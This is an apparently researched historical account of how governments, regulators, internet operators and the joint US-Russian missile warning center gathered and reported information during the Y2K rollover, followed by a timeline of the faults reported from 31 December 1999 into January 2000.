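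Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Year 2000 Problem Readiness Status* (1999) describes the country's reporting network. Banks, power companies and other important industries reported to the ministry responsible for them, and local governments reported to the Ministry of Home Affairs. The ministries passed the information to a crisis center at the prime minister's residence. The government planned to gather and publish information whether or not anything major happened. Ministries would check their own systems over the holiday and ask companies to do the same. The foreign ministry sent Japan's status to the IY2KCC and to embassies, and collected news from both. The crisis center opened at 6 p.m. on 31 December, two hours before midnight in New Zealand.

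Britain set a higher threshold for reporting problems. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of the country's Y2K work, told the House of Commons on 15 December that the Government Millennium Centre would collect information from departments about any "significant" millennium problems in their sectors (Hansard (1999)). The centre would run from 31 December to 7 January in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, with more than 200 people involved. It would be linked to similar centers in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the English regions. The government had rehearsed the arrangements on 26 October.

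In the British system, a company's fault reached the center only if the responsible department heard of it and thought it serious. Some departments had no legal power to demand information from private firms. The center's staff used a password-protected website, a database of incidents and an electronic map. They also watched for trouble unrelated to computers, since Beckett expected that bad weather or the size of the celebrations might cause as much disruption as the date change.

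Britain, unusually, let television, radio and newspaper journalists work inside its center, with access to officials and ministers, and Beckett promised that the government would not control what they reported. A public website carried bulletins on Britain and the rest of the world and corrections to false stories. InternetNews' *UK Government Launches Bug-Tracking Site* reported that the first bulletins would appear at about noon on 31 December, an hour after New Zealand reached midnight.

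In New Zealand, the bodies that collected reports were separate from those that judged them. The Y2K Readiness Commission (1999), which led the country's preparations, set out the plan in September. Local utilities, such as a city's water supplier, would report actual and potential incidents to one of 16 regional monitoring centers. A company that operated in several regions would report an outage to the center for the region where it happened. The regional centers would pass reports to a national monitoring center in the Beehive, the government building in Wellington. The police, hospitals and fire service would report to the national center through their own headquarters.

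The Ministry for Emergency Management ran this system and would coordinate the response if an incident affected several sectors. The commission had its own Y2K Status Centre in the same building to evaluate the incidents, identify which were Y2K problems, and inform the government, the media, other countries and the IY2KCC in Washington.

The ministry tested parts of the system between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. on the night of 8 September, as the date changed to 9/9/99. The ICC also used the date change for practice. According to the Y2K Readiness Commission, none of the key utilities had reported a fault by noon the next day, and several had used the date to practice their own procedures.

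In Australia, the Reserve Bank and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, set up a joint communications center for the financial sector. The Treasurer, Costello (1999), said in *Update on Year 2000 Preparedness in the Australian Financial Sector* that the center would keep the regulators informed over the date change and let them talk to financial institutions and the government. He did not say how serious a problem had to be before a bank should report it.

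South Africa had a national operations room by December 1998. Companies sent it electronic reports on their repair progress, and the Johannesburg Stock Exchange threatened to delist any company that did not disclose its Y2K status. The rule was tougher than any the other countries applied to private firms over the rollover, but it covered preparations, not live failures.

| Center | Who reported | What they had to report | Where the reports went |
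|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ministries, local governments, important industries | Any glitch that might be related to Y2K | Crisis center at the prime minister's residence, then the IY2KCC through the foreign ministry |
| United Kingdom | Government departments, for their sectors | "Significant" millennium problems | Government Millennium Centre, then ministers and the media |
| New Zealand | Utilities and emergency services | Actual and potential incidents | Regional and national monitoring centers, then the Y2K Status Centre and the IY2KCC |
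| Australia (finance only) | Financial institutions and their regulators | No threshold announced | Joint center of the two regulators, then the government |

Because the thresholds differed, the number of faults a country reported was a poor measure of how badly Y2K had affected it. Suppose a small water company's billing program had failed while its taps kept running. In Japan, the company's report should have reached Tokyo, since the date might have been the cause. In New Zealand, staff would have had to decide whether a billing fault counted as an incident when the water supply had not stopped. In Britain, the responsible department would probably not have considered it significant. All three countries would have shown green for food and water on Global Status Watch, but only Japan would have been certain to include the fault on its national list. Anyone who compared the lists might have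 concluded that Japan had repaired its computers badly.

### Why outsiders knew so little

Even a well-organized government struggled to judge the state of other countries. Beckett told the Commons that "we have less information about other countries," so she could not be confident that they would avoid problems. The Foreign Office had asked its embassies to contact the organizations that ran power, telephones and other services in each country. It then published a statement on each country's readiness, and its website received more than 2.5 million hits in the first week.

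The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) reprints the statement on France. The British embassy in Paris had information on official circulars, action plans and the programs of large companies, and a June 1999 survey in which 66 percent of sole traders said they planned to do nothing about the problem. The statement opens with a disclaimer that the embassy does not guarantee the accuracy of any of this information. If British diplomats could not vouch for their information about France, they were unlikely to do better in countries where they had fewer contacts.

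The Foreign Office worried that what it published might offend governments, so it gave businesses some of its information in confidential briefings. It also checked its public statements with the countries concerned, which helped to correct mistakes but may have let those governments argue for kinder wording.

The IY2KCC also found that public reports usually described the situation weeks or even months earlier, because gathering, summarizing and checking the data took time. As the deadline approached, countries put finishing repairs ahead of writing reports, and outsiders' information fell further behind. Many private bodies had detailed databases on equipment and suppliers but kept them closed for liability, security or commercial reasons. The center did not think this secrecy had hidden much, because private information about whole organizations, such as airports, usually turned out to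 be no better than what was already public.

The IY2KCC noted that many organizations had never fully inventoried their critical systems before Y2K. The British government had never tried to map how its country's essential services depended on one another until it hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which identified 58 main processes and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones. Since even the British government had lacked such a map, few outsiders could have had one of another country.

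The biggest gap in information was how much each country's services depended on computers. The Senate committee concluded that, despite the work of the UN, the World Bank and the IY2KCC, "little is known about the level of automation in other countries' infrastructures". Surveys before the rollover mostly measured countries' progress on repairs. But a power company that had fixed 40 percent of its systems might have been safer than one that had fixed 95 percent, if engineers at the first still ran the plant by hand and the second could not run without its software.

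McConnell described the same distinction to reporters on 3 January. He said most countries used computers in their power and telephone systems mainly for management information, and a failure there could "gum up the works" without cutting off service. He admitted that experts might have overestimated the danger to such systems "by a little bit".

A country's customers were often the best judges of its dependence on computers. In 1999 some analysts feared that Y2K would interrupt Russia's exports of natural gas. The Finnish gas company bought all its gas from Russia, but it publicly dismissed the idea, and Y2K did not interrupt the exports.

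## Separate reporting networks for nuclear plants, banks and missile warning

Global Status Watch could be open to everyone because each country posted only a color for each sector. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and military officers each had their own closed network because they needed to exchange more detail and did not want the public to see all of it. News of a small fault at a reactor might cause alarm, and naming a bank with payment problems might start a run on it. The American and Russian militaries also wanted to hide how well their missile-warning sensors worked, even while their officers watched for launches together.

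The worry about alarm was reasonable. On 31 December, nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Georgia had minor problems unrelated to the date. According to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999), reports then circulated in Washington that Y2K had shut down a unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the plant had to issue a statement calling the reports false.

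### Nuclear plants

Willemssen and Rhodes (1999) told Congress in *Y2K Computing Challenge* that, as of October 1999, American officials had little current information about Y2K repairs at the 331 nuclear power plants outside the United States. Russia and Ukraine, which together had 45 of those plants, caused the most concern. A US intelligence official had testified that month that both countries had started repairs late and lacked the money and staff to finish them.

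The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed the Y2K Early Warning System (YEWS) so that regulators and plant operators could share news during the rollover. Members could use its secure website to report the condition of their nuclear plants, the local electricity grid and telephone links. The grid mattered because a reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down. If the outside supply fails and the backup generators do not start, the core can overheat. Many countries, especially in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, had stockpiled at least three weeks of diesel fuel for those generators, according to Howard.

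The agency said in a press release that any country could join free of charge if it accepted the terms of use, but that each user had to request access formally and show a good reason for wanting it (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1999)). It gave security as the reason for the restriction.

YEWS had a lower reporting threshold than the existing emergency systems, and members could report events that involved no risk of radiation. For example, a plant's turbine vibration monitor might fail at midnight. The reactor would be safe, so nobody would send an emergency notice, but an operator further west with the same monitor would want to know. In late October, the Peach Bottom 3 reactor in Pennsylvania still had a turbine vibration monitor that needed repair.

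Members could also use YEWS to report that the date change had caused no problems. But the system was voluntary, so a regulator's silence did not show whether problems had occurred.

The agency tested YEWS on 15 October 1999, together with a drill by the US regulator, and 13 countries sent in sample status reports. By early November, 25 countries had named more than 200 contacts. Eight of these countries, including Austria and Ireland, had no working nuclear power plants and presumably wanted to know about their neighbors' plants. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was among the 25. According to Howard, 33 of the 34 countries with nuclear power had joined by December, which must have included Russia, Ukraine or both. Willemssen and Rhodes counted 32 countries with nuclear power, but on either count nearly all of them had joined.

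Governments had a second channel through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that oversees nuclear safety and safeguards. The IAEA's *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) announced that by 10:30 a.m. Greenwich time on 1 January, every country with nuclear plants had confirmed that the date change had caused no incident affecting safety. That was two and a half hours after midnight on the US Pacific coast, where the last reactors reached 2000. The IAEA could therefore report on every country with nuclear plants, which YEWS could not guarantee, but its reports covered a much narrower subject. A country could truthfully report no safety incident to the IAEA while several of its plants had broken monitors.

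### Banks and internet operators

Four international committees of financial regulators set up the Joint Year 2000 Council in April 1998 to coordinate their work on the date problem. The committees represented supervisors of banks, insurers, securities markets and payment systems. Roger Ferguson, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, chaired the council.

The council's most practical contribution to the rollover itself was a worldwide database of contacts. A supervisor in Frankfurt who heard that a bank in Tokyo could not make payments could look up the right Japanese official and call. In the Bank for International Settlements' *Guidance on Year 2000 contingency planning for financial market authorities* (1999), the council also announced advice to regulators on how to exchange information and what to tell the public.

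After meeting with banks and other firms on 1 July 1999, the council said that regulators and companies still needed to refine how they would exchange information during the transition, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Joint Year 2000 Council's Round Table meeting indicates progress on readiness* (1999). It planned meetings in five regions for September and October. Neither announcement set a threshold for reporting a problem or a schedule for reports. National centers, such as the joint one that Australia's two financial regulators ran, had to decide for themselves which problems to report abroad.

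Ferguson said that markets depend on public confidence, and he wanted the media to keep its reporting balanced. A supervisor could act on an unconfirmed report that a bank's payments were late, but if customers read the same report on a public website, they might empty their accounts before anyone had checked it. Keeping such reports private, however, meant that customers had to take the regulators' word that all was well.

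Internet providers, by contrast, discussed their plans on the public mailing list of the North American Network Operators Group. On 29 December someone asked on the list whether the first providers to reach 2000 had set up a conference call. Abley (1999) replied from New Zealand that several providers there would post status messages to another list, which a colleague had set up for Y2K reports, and named four large New Zealand carriers that people could contact directly. bmanning (1999) added that Asia-Pacific providers would have a conference call, and that he expected the results to appear on the Y2K list too.

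Nobody had to apply for access or decide whether a fault was serious enough to post. The operators' networks connected to each other, so the person who could fix a problem might work for any of hundreds of companies, and a closed list could easily have left that person out. The operators also had less reason than banks to fear publicity, because an internet provider's customers have no deposits to withdraw. Readers had to judge whether each message was reliable, which was easier for engineers who knew each other than it would have been for the public.

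### Russian and American officers in Colorado

The most closely guarded network was at the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, on the second floor of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Russian and American officers there watched together for missile launches.

The United States and Russia both kept nuclear missiles ready for launch on warning, which means firing back after satellites and radars report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Leaders would have six to ten minutes to decide, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side*. Experts feared that a Y2K fault could make a sensor report a false attack or leave Russian commanders unable to see anything, though they did not expect the date change to launch a missile by itself.

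Steven Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, told The Washington Times (1999) that Russia's missile warning system had lost many of its radars when the Soviet Union broke up and that Russia could not afford to replace all of its aging satellites. Peter Pry, a congressional staff member and former CIA analyst, thought people had exaggerated the Y2K danger, but he worried about a radar going dark. He said Russian generals might then ask themselves, "Is this the first wave of attack?" The Pentagon insisted that there was no chance of a deadly mistake, but it had spent $10 million on fixing Russian weapons computers and had installed backup telephone connections for the Moscow-Washington hotline.

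Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had agreed in September 1998 to share information about missile launches and to consider a permanent joint center. The permanent center could not be ready in time for the rollover, so officials planned a temporary one. In spring 1999 Russia stopped cooperating to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo conflict. The two defense ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, signed an agreement on 13 September, and officials settled the last details in October.

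Sources disagree about the center's dates, staffing and cost. Scoblic's *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia*, written shortly beforehand, said that the center would open on 10 December, that 18 Russian officers would arrive on 21 December and that the joint watch would start on 30 December. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* says that 18 Russians worked there from 21 December to 16 January, while the Los Angeles Times gives 30 December to 15 January. The dates probably differ because some writers counted the officers' arrival and training and others counted only the round-the-clock watch. An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, said that about 20 Russians were expected. In September, Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* reported an expected cost of about $8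 million, but the Los Angeles Times later reported $4.5 million.

Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They saw data from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which collected signals from US satellites and radars at its warning center under Cheyenne Mountain, 12 miles away. The data reached the crew only after NORAD had processed it. For each launch, the two sides had agreed to share seven facts:

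- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
- the direction
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of rocket
- whether there was one missile or several

American officials wanted Russia to provide data from its own sensors as well. Russia refused because it did not want to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of its system, but its officers could pass on information by voice. If the screens showed a launch, the crew would discuss it and the Russians would report to Moscow over a secure telephone line.

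If a Russian radar had gone blank at five past midnight in Moscow, the duty officer there could have telephoned a colleague in Colorado to ask whether American satellites had detected any launches. The colleague would have checked the screen and said they had not. This was the most useful message the center could have sent, but it would have helped only if the duty officer trusted both his colleague and the screen.

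The crews did detect real launches on 31 December, when Russia fired short-range Scud missiles at Chechnya during its war with separatists there. Nextgov reported one missile and the Los Angeles Times reported three. The center's rules covered only missiles that flew at least 500 kilometers, and the Scuds fell short of that. American satellites still detected them, because the United States had improved its satellites after the 1991 Gulf War to pick up short-range missiles. The threshold therefore reflected what the two governments had agreed to discuss rather than what the sensors could detect. That evening, officials at the Pentagon and the ICC told reporters about a launch and said it was unrelated to Y2K.

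The table compares the three closed networks with the operators' list.

| Network | Who had access | What people reported | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YEWS (nuclear plants) | Approved regulators and operators | Minor faults, grid and telephone problems, or no problems | Close to real time |
| Joint Year 2000 Council (finance) | Financial regulators | No common threshold in the 1999 announcements | As fast as officials could reach each other |
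| Colorado center (missile warning) | Mixed crews and the two militaries | Launches of 500 kilometers or more | Real-time screens, then a telephone line to Moscow |
| Internet operators' list | Anyone who subscribed | Anything a member chose to post | As soon as someone wrote a message |

The speed of each network suited the decisions that depended on it. A regulator could spend an hour checking a report of a failed turbine monitor. Russian commanders who thought they were under attack would have had only a few minutes to decide how to respond, so the officers in Colorado needed a screen and an open line.

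### The center in Moscow that never opened

American officers expected to use what they learned in Colorado at a permanent center in Moscow. On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed an agreement to create it as the Joint Data Exchange Center. *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as building on the Colorado center.

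Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would staff the center around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of agreements on announcing missile launches. This time Russia would also supply information from its own warning system. The center would first cover the two countries' long-range missiles. The second phase would add ballistic missiles that flew more than 1,500 kilometers or rose above 500 kilometers, and the third would lower the distance threshold to 500 kilometers and cover more launches by other countries.

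The data would be less precise than what each country's own system collected. Steinbruner notes that the agreement required countries to report a launch's direction only to the nearest degree. For a missile flying 8,000 kilometers, one degree moves the landing point by roughly 100 kilometers. Reports would give the number of objects only as "single" or "multiple", so officers could not tell from them whether two missiles were coming or 200. He thought the limits were meant to protect each side's sensors from the other's scrutiny.

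The two governments signed a more detailed memorandum in December 2000. George W. Bush became president a month later, and his administration put the agreement under review. By June 2001 the building in Moscow was empty, and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there. In a Fox News (2015) story written in about 2001, a Pentagon official said Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. He hoped to open the center for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides could settle these issues within two months.

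The disagreement over American plans for missile defense was larger than the one over taxes, and Russia refused to carry out the December memorandum while the United States kept developing missile defenses with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration restarted talks but made little progress. Alberque and colleagues write that the two governments abandoned the effort after Russia violated the INF Treaty, which had banned a class of ground-launched missiles.

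An older, simpler arrangement has lasted. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including where the missile will take off and land. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Neither side has since accused the other of failing to send launch notices, which Alberque and colleagues take as a sign that both still send them. According to Time, Russia used to send the American center more than 1,000 messages a year, mostly under New START, but has sent only occasional launch notices since it suspended the treaty in 2023.

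Launch notices let an officer know in advance that a missile on the radar will be a test. They do not help with the problem that worried officials in 1999, which was that a satellite might report a missile that nobody launched. In that case the officer needs to know what the other side's sensors are detecting at that moment, and no joint center exists to provide this.

Governments are still trying to extend advance notice of launches. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries asked all states to announce ballistic missile and space launches at least a day ahead, according to *США совместно с 40 странами призвали заранее информировать о запусках ракет* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета. They directed the request above all at countries with nuclear weapons and asked for the launch site, rocket class and direction.

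### Would shared warning data prevent an accidental launch?

Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons analyst and former missile launch officer, called the Colorado center "just a Band-Aid" that distracted attention from Russia's weakening control over its arsenal. The Washington Times asked which the Russians would believe if Moscow's system reported an attack and the Americans in Colorado said there was none. The Russian officers there would see only signals that the Americans had already processed.

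Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russia's nuclear forces, argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that sharing warning data or repairing Russia's sensors was more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one.

Podvig argued that American submarines can fire from close to Russia, so their missiles could reach Moscow in about 15 minutes or less, and Russian radars would detect them late. Russia might have confirmation from both satellites and radar only 10 to 17 minutes before impact, while the United States would usually have it 20 to 25 minutes before. He concluded that the Soviet Union had planned for this by assuming that an attack would come only during a crisis, when it would have time to raise its forces' readiness. In peacetime, Russian commanders therefore had a strong bias against launching based on a warning.

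Russian operators had also learned to doubt their decaying system, which Podvig thought made a false alarm less dangerous. If outsiders repaired the system quickly, operators might trust it more than they should. He thought the American system gave fewer false alarms, but that its officers might be less likely to question one.

A data exchange would add new connections to systems that were already hard to predict. If one side's sensors showed an attack and the other side reported nothing, the difference itself could look suspicious, even though the exchange is meant to help in exactly this situation. Podvig wrote that the two sides could easily sort it out on a normal day but might not manage it in a crisis. He proposed instead that both countries quietly take their missiles off alert most of the time, so that neither could launch them immediately in response to a false warning.

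Podvig had earlier been more worried about Russia's poor sensors. In March 2000 he co-wrote an article, available from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, warning that the decay of Russia's warning satellites was raising the risk of accidental war. The article also described a 1979 episode that counts against his later view. Someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a computer at Cheyenne Mountain. The Americans recognized the false alarm when they looked at raw data from their warning satellites, a second, independent source that showed no launches.

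Shipler (2022) makes a similar point about Russia. Podvig told him that radar warnings come too late to be a useful check on the satellites, but in 1983 Soviet radar did provide that check after a satellite reported five American missiles. Another specialist he quotes fears that if Russia could not assess an attack at all, it might give officers in the field advance authority to launch, to be sure of retaliating. A mistake could then set off a "gigantic, spasmodic launch" of its whole arsenal.

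Steinbruner, who wrote a few years before Podvig, also thought that a limited exchange could fail in a crisis. He proposed sharing much more, including the raw signals and the methods for interpreting them, so that both sides would see the same picture at once. Each side would have to give up the ability to surprise the other, which he considered worthwhile for the United States. The Cato Institute published an argument for improving Russia's own satellites instead, because Russians might not believe American data. Podvig objected to that too, because he thought operators would trust the repaired satellites too quickly.

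Russian and American experts reconsidered the question in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021). They concluded that a second source is a useful cross-check even for a country that trusts its own sensors more, but acknowledged that relations between the two governments had so far ruled out cooperation.

The disagreement depends largely on how Russian commanders behave when their own system reports an attack. The best-known cases partly support Podvig. In 1983 the Soviet officer on duty decided that the satellite warning was false, and sunlight reflected off clouds had in fact triggered it. In January 1995 Russian radar picked up a research rocket launched from Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. The Los Angeles Times says Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack. But in a Russian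 newspaper account collected by Russia Matters, an officer says staff at the warning station quickly saw that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and posed no danger.

Two peacetime cases cannot show what would happen in a crisis, and neither can the Colorado center. Both governments thought a false alarm was unlikely but had spent months preparing for one, so a Russian officer who saw one would have had an innocent explanation ready. Steinbruner thought the real danger would come during a confrontation, even one as mild as the 1999 tension over Kosovo, when Russia had stopped working on the center.

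## What the centers reported, 31 December 1999 to 29 February 2000

New Zealand's clocks reached 2000 at 11:00 Greenwich time (GMT) on 31 December, 6 a.m. in Washington. Two hours later, officials told reporters that the country was still performing well. The only fault they had noticed was that callers had overloaded the international telephone lines, according to the news report *New Zealand OK in Y2K* (1999). An hour after that, with 15 hours left until midnight on the American east coast, the ministry in charge of monitoring announced that there had been no significant incidents and that several of its regional centers were closing.

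Australian officials were more cautious. Senator Ian Campbell made the government's first statement when six of the eight states and territories had entered 2000, probably between 9 and 9:30 a.m. in Washington (14:00 to 14:30 GMT). According to ITWeb's *Australia enters Y2K calm and confident* (1999), he reported some congested telephone services but no Y2K problems. Electricity and air services seemed normal, but he was still waiting for formal confirmation. At 11:15 a.m. Washington time (16:15 GMT), 75 minutes after midnight in Japan, the Japanese government announced that all sectors were functioning normally, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' log.

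Around midday in Washington (17:00 GMT), Koskinen and Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, told reporters what the US government had heard. Minnesota Public Radio (1999) broadcast the briefing, in which they credited many different channels:

- American embassies and consulates reported normal operations in Australia, Fiji, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.
- The US military had found no date faults at its base on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll.
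- Emergency managers on Guam told FEMA by conference call that all services were working, a plane had landed and a baby had been born.
- The company that runs New Zealand's main oil refinery reported a normal changeover.
- New Zealand's central bank said that its markets had enough cash.
- Russia's atomic energy ministry told the US energy secretary, Bill Richardson, that the small Bilibino nuclear plant in the far east of Russia was running normally. It was the first nuclear plant in the world to reach 2000.

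Pickering said the government would not release reports on individual countries unless circumstances especially warranted it. Countries were posting their own reports on Global Status Watch, where anyone could read them. The one date problem Koskinen described was on Guam, which was issuing food stamps on paper because its electronic system was not ready. The Agriculture Department had expected this.

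The first false alarm came from London. Minnesota Public Radio reported that hackers had broken into an official British website and posted a warning that the millennium bug had stopped the trains.

By 6 p.m. in Washington (23:00 GMT), 36 countries had reported to the IY2KCC, all saying that things were running smoothly, according to *World Checking In*, which names only 35 of them. The list included Greece, where 2000 had begun only an hour earlier, and Kazakhstan. On 6 January, Kazakhstan told the IY2KCC that workers had been running a power station in Ekibastuz by hand since New Year's Day. The company had no money to replace its old computers, and each generating unit had 250 devices to control. Kazakhstan's first report may still have been correct, because the codes described service and the station was still producing power.

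### Midnight in Greenwich

Spain's industry ministry received one of the first reports of trouble at a nuclear plant at 12:55 a.m. Madrid time (23:55 GMT, 6:55 p.m. in Washington). The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) recorded that a calculation program had failed at the Garoña plant and that staff at Zorita had trouble getting into restricted areas. Engineers fixed the first fault immediately and the second within two hours.

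Five minutes after the Spanish report, computers that ran on Greenwich time changed date worldwide. At eight American sites, a system that warns controllers of wind shear showed an error and stopped working. Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction that can bring down a plane during landing or takeoff. The sites were Atlanta, Chicago, Denver, New Orleans, Orlando, St. Louis, Tampa and New York's LaGuardia airport. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) field staff restarted the equipment, which took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes, depending on the site. The FAA had no backup for it, so bad weather that evening could have disrupted flights, according to Willemssen.

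Ten minutes after Greenwich midnight, a second weather system began dating its data 2010. It then rejected new information from the National Weather Service and stopped properly updating 13 of the stations that brief pilots. The contractor reloaded the software, and everything was normal again in about two hours. Both reports came from the FAA.

These faults hit airports in three American time zones at the same moment, with no warning from New Zealand.

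### The satellite failure

The most serious failure of the night also began at 7 p.m. Washington time. A ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, could no longer process data from one satellite system. The satellites kept working. Myers (2000) reported in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* that a military official had indicated the system took images.

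Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre explained the failure to reporters at briefings on 1 and 4 January. The table relies mainly on what he said there.

| Washington time | Greenwich time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., 31 December | 00:00, 1 January | The ground station fails |
| About 9 p.m. | 02:00 | Rear Admiral Robert Willard briefs reporters without knowing about the failure; word reaches the Pentagon's command center as he finishes |
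| 10:45 p.m. | 03:45 | Hamre hears about it |
| 11:45 p.m. | 04:45 | Backup procedures are working |
| Noon, 1 January | 17:00 | Hamre tells the public |
| Late afternoon, 2 January | Late evening | Normal service returns |

The public therefore learned of the failure 17 hours after it began, but the ICC knew sooner. At the 4 January briefing (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000), Hamre said the original failure had been reported directly to the ICC, though he did not know when his staff had sent the ICC more details. Defense reports reached the ICC over the department's secured line, not through the ICRS.

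Some of the reported times conflict. Murray (2000), in *Defense*, wrote that Hamre heard about the failure at about 2 a.m. This is unlikely, because Hamre said he had privately told several reporters before the midnight fireworks that he had a problem he did not yet understand. The outage may also have lasted longer than the two to three hours Hamre gave on 1 January. If the backup was not working until 11:45 p.m., the station had processed nothing for nearly five hours. Willemssen wrote that full service returned on 3 January, a day later than Hamre's date.

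A spokesman for the reconnaissance office told Murray that the backup worked at about 50 percent of normal capacity at first and improved over the weekend. Hamre said it had covered all high-priority needs. He attributed the fault to the lack of a complete test, which engineers could not run because the station was always in use and had no spare. They had tested the station in segments, which all worked, and the fault appeared only when the segments ran together.

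He gave two reasons for the delay in telling the public. On 1 January he said he had not known about the failure at the time of the evening briefing, according to the Department of Defense's transcript. On 4 January he added that he would probably have said nothing anyway until the system was working, because the United States was on alert for terrorist attacks. "I'm going to protect the country," he told a reporter who pressed him. But CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* pointed out that Pentagon officials had said repeatedly on New Year's Eve that Y2K had not affected any defense systems. By 13 January the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, was denying a newspaper story about a vast loss of data and complaining at a Department of Defense briefing that the matter had become a test of credibility with the press.

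Other governments also had an incomplete picture that night. At 08:45 GMT on 1 January (3:45 a.m. in Washington), Britain's Government Millennium Centre announced that the situation was quiet at home and abroad, in a bulletin that McCullagh (2000) forwarded to a mailing list as *Y2K has no visible effect in UK*. The ground station had failed almost nine hours earlier, but the American government had not yet told the public.

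### New Year's weekend in the United States

The rollover inside the United States produced little news. By 3:15 a.m. (08:15 GMT) the last reactors on the Pacific coast had reported to their regulator, which announced that all 103 operating nuclear plants had come through safely (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000)). Later that day Koskinen listed the American problems so far as the satellite system and minor faults at five nuclear plants, at the passenger railway Amtrak and in an empty federal building in Omaha, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recorded that the Omaha building's security system had frozen with the doors open. The government's property managers were inspecting federal buildings that weekend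 to find such faults before employees came back.

The Energy Department found another fault by testing a system it did not normally run at weekends. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the software that tracked nuclear material had begun naming files with four-digit years, while the program that transferred them was still set up for two-digit years. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they had corrected the fault.

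The Defense Department had its own information on foreign services from more than 100 overseas bases. All of them had checked in by noon on 1 January, Willard said, and they reported normal conditions on base and in the services that the host countries supplied. Hamre mentioned a cash register in Okinawa that failed to process receipts and a power cut on Diego Garcia that might have had nothing to do with the date.

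Japan published its first details about nuclear plants at 02:00 GMT on 1 January (9 p.m. on 31 December in Washington), 11 hours after its own midnight. The foreign ministry's log lists reports on the process computers at the Onagawa plant and on a monitoring system in Ishikawa prefecture. Neither fault interrupted the power supply, so the earlier announcement that all sectors were functioning normally remained accurate.

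### The first working days

On Monday 3 January, many business programs ran for the first time since the rollover. That morning McConnell announced that the IY2KCC had received "all green" reports from 135 countries. Coordinators from ten countries told him on a conference call that they were relaxing their monitoring, according to International Information Programs.

On the same day, the agency that ran Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, learned that a bank could not receive electronic payment files from six of its contractors. Medicare's business partners noticed this fault first. The contractors sent the files on diskettes by overnight mail until the bank fixed its software on 6 January. At least $50 million in payments to hospitals, nursing homes and similar providers arrived a day late, but within the 30 days the agency had to pay. Another problem built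 up over the first two weeks of January, when one contractor received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not updated their systems.

By the coordinators' call on 4 January, at 6 a.m. in Washington (11:00 GMT), 142 countries had sent reports to Global Status Watch. Of these, 74 had filed or updated a report since people returned to work, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The other 68 reports dated from the holiday, when many offices had not yet used their systems. The 142 included every country that had reported, while McConnell's 135 the day before included only those that had reported green for everything. The number taking part eventually reached 159, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center.

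McConnell named two outages on the call, in Venezuela and Rwanda. Most of the other news was about problems at small companies, such as invoicing faults in Morocco and Chile. The table lists the two outages and other faults that surfaced after the weekend, along with the channel that first reported each one.

| Reported | Fault | First channel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago could not pass on about $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks until the next day | The bank itself |
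| 3 January | A telephone system refused some unemployment claims: about 100 in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky | The two states |
| By 4 January | A temperature gauge failed at a Venezuelan aluminium plant | Reports to the IY2KCC |
| By 4 January | Rwanda's customs system failed | Reports to the IY2KCC |
| 5 January | Grenada's customs service was working by hand and expected to continue until 30 January | Global Status Watch |
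| 12 January | Messages between two banks in Sudan ran two days late | Global Status Watch |

Ten American states used the telephone system that failed in Florida and Kentucky, but the fault was in custom code and the other eight had no trouble. The IY2KCC's list gives 60 institutions for Chicago instead of 68.

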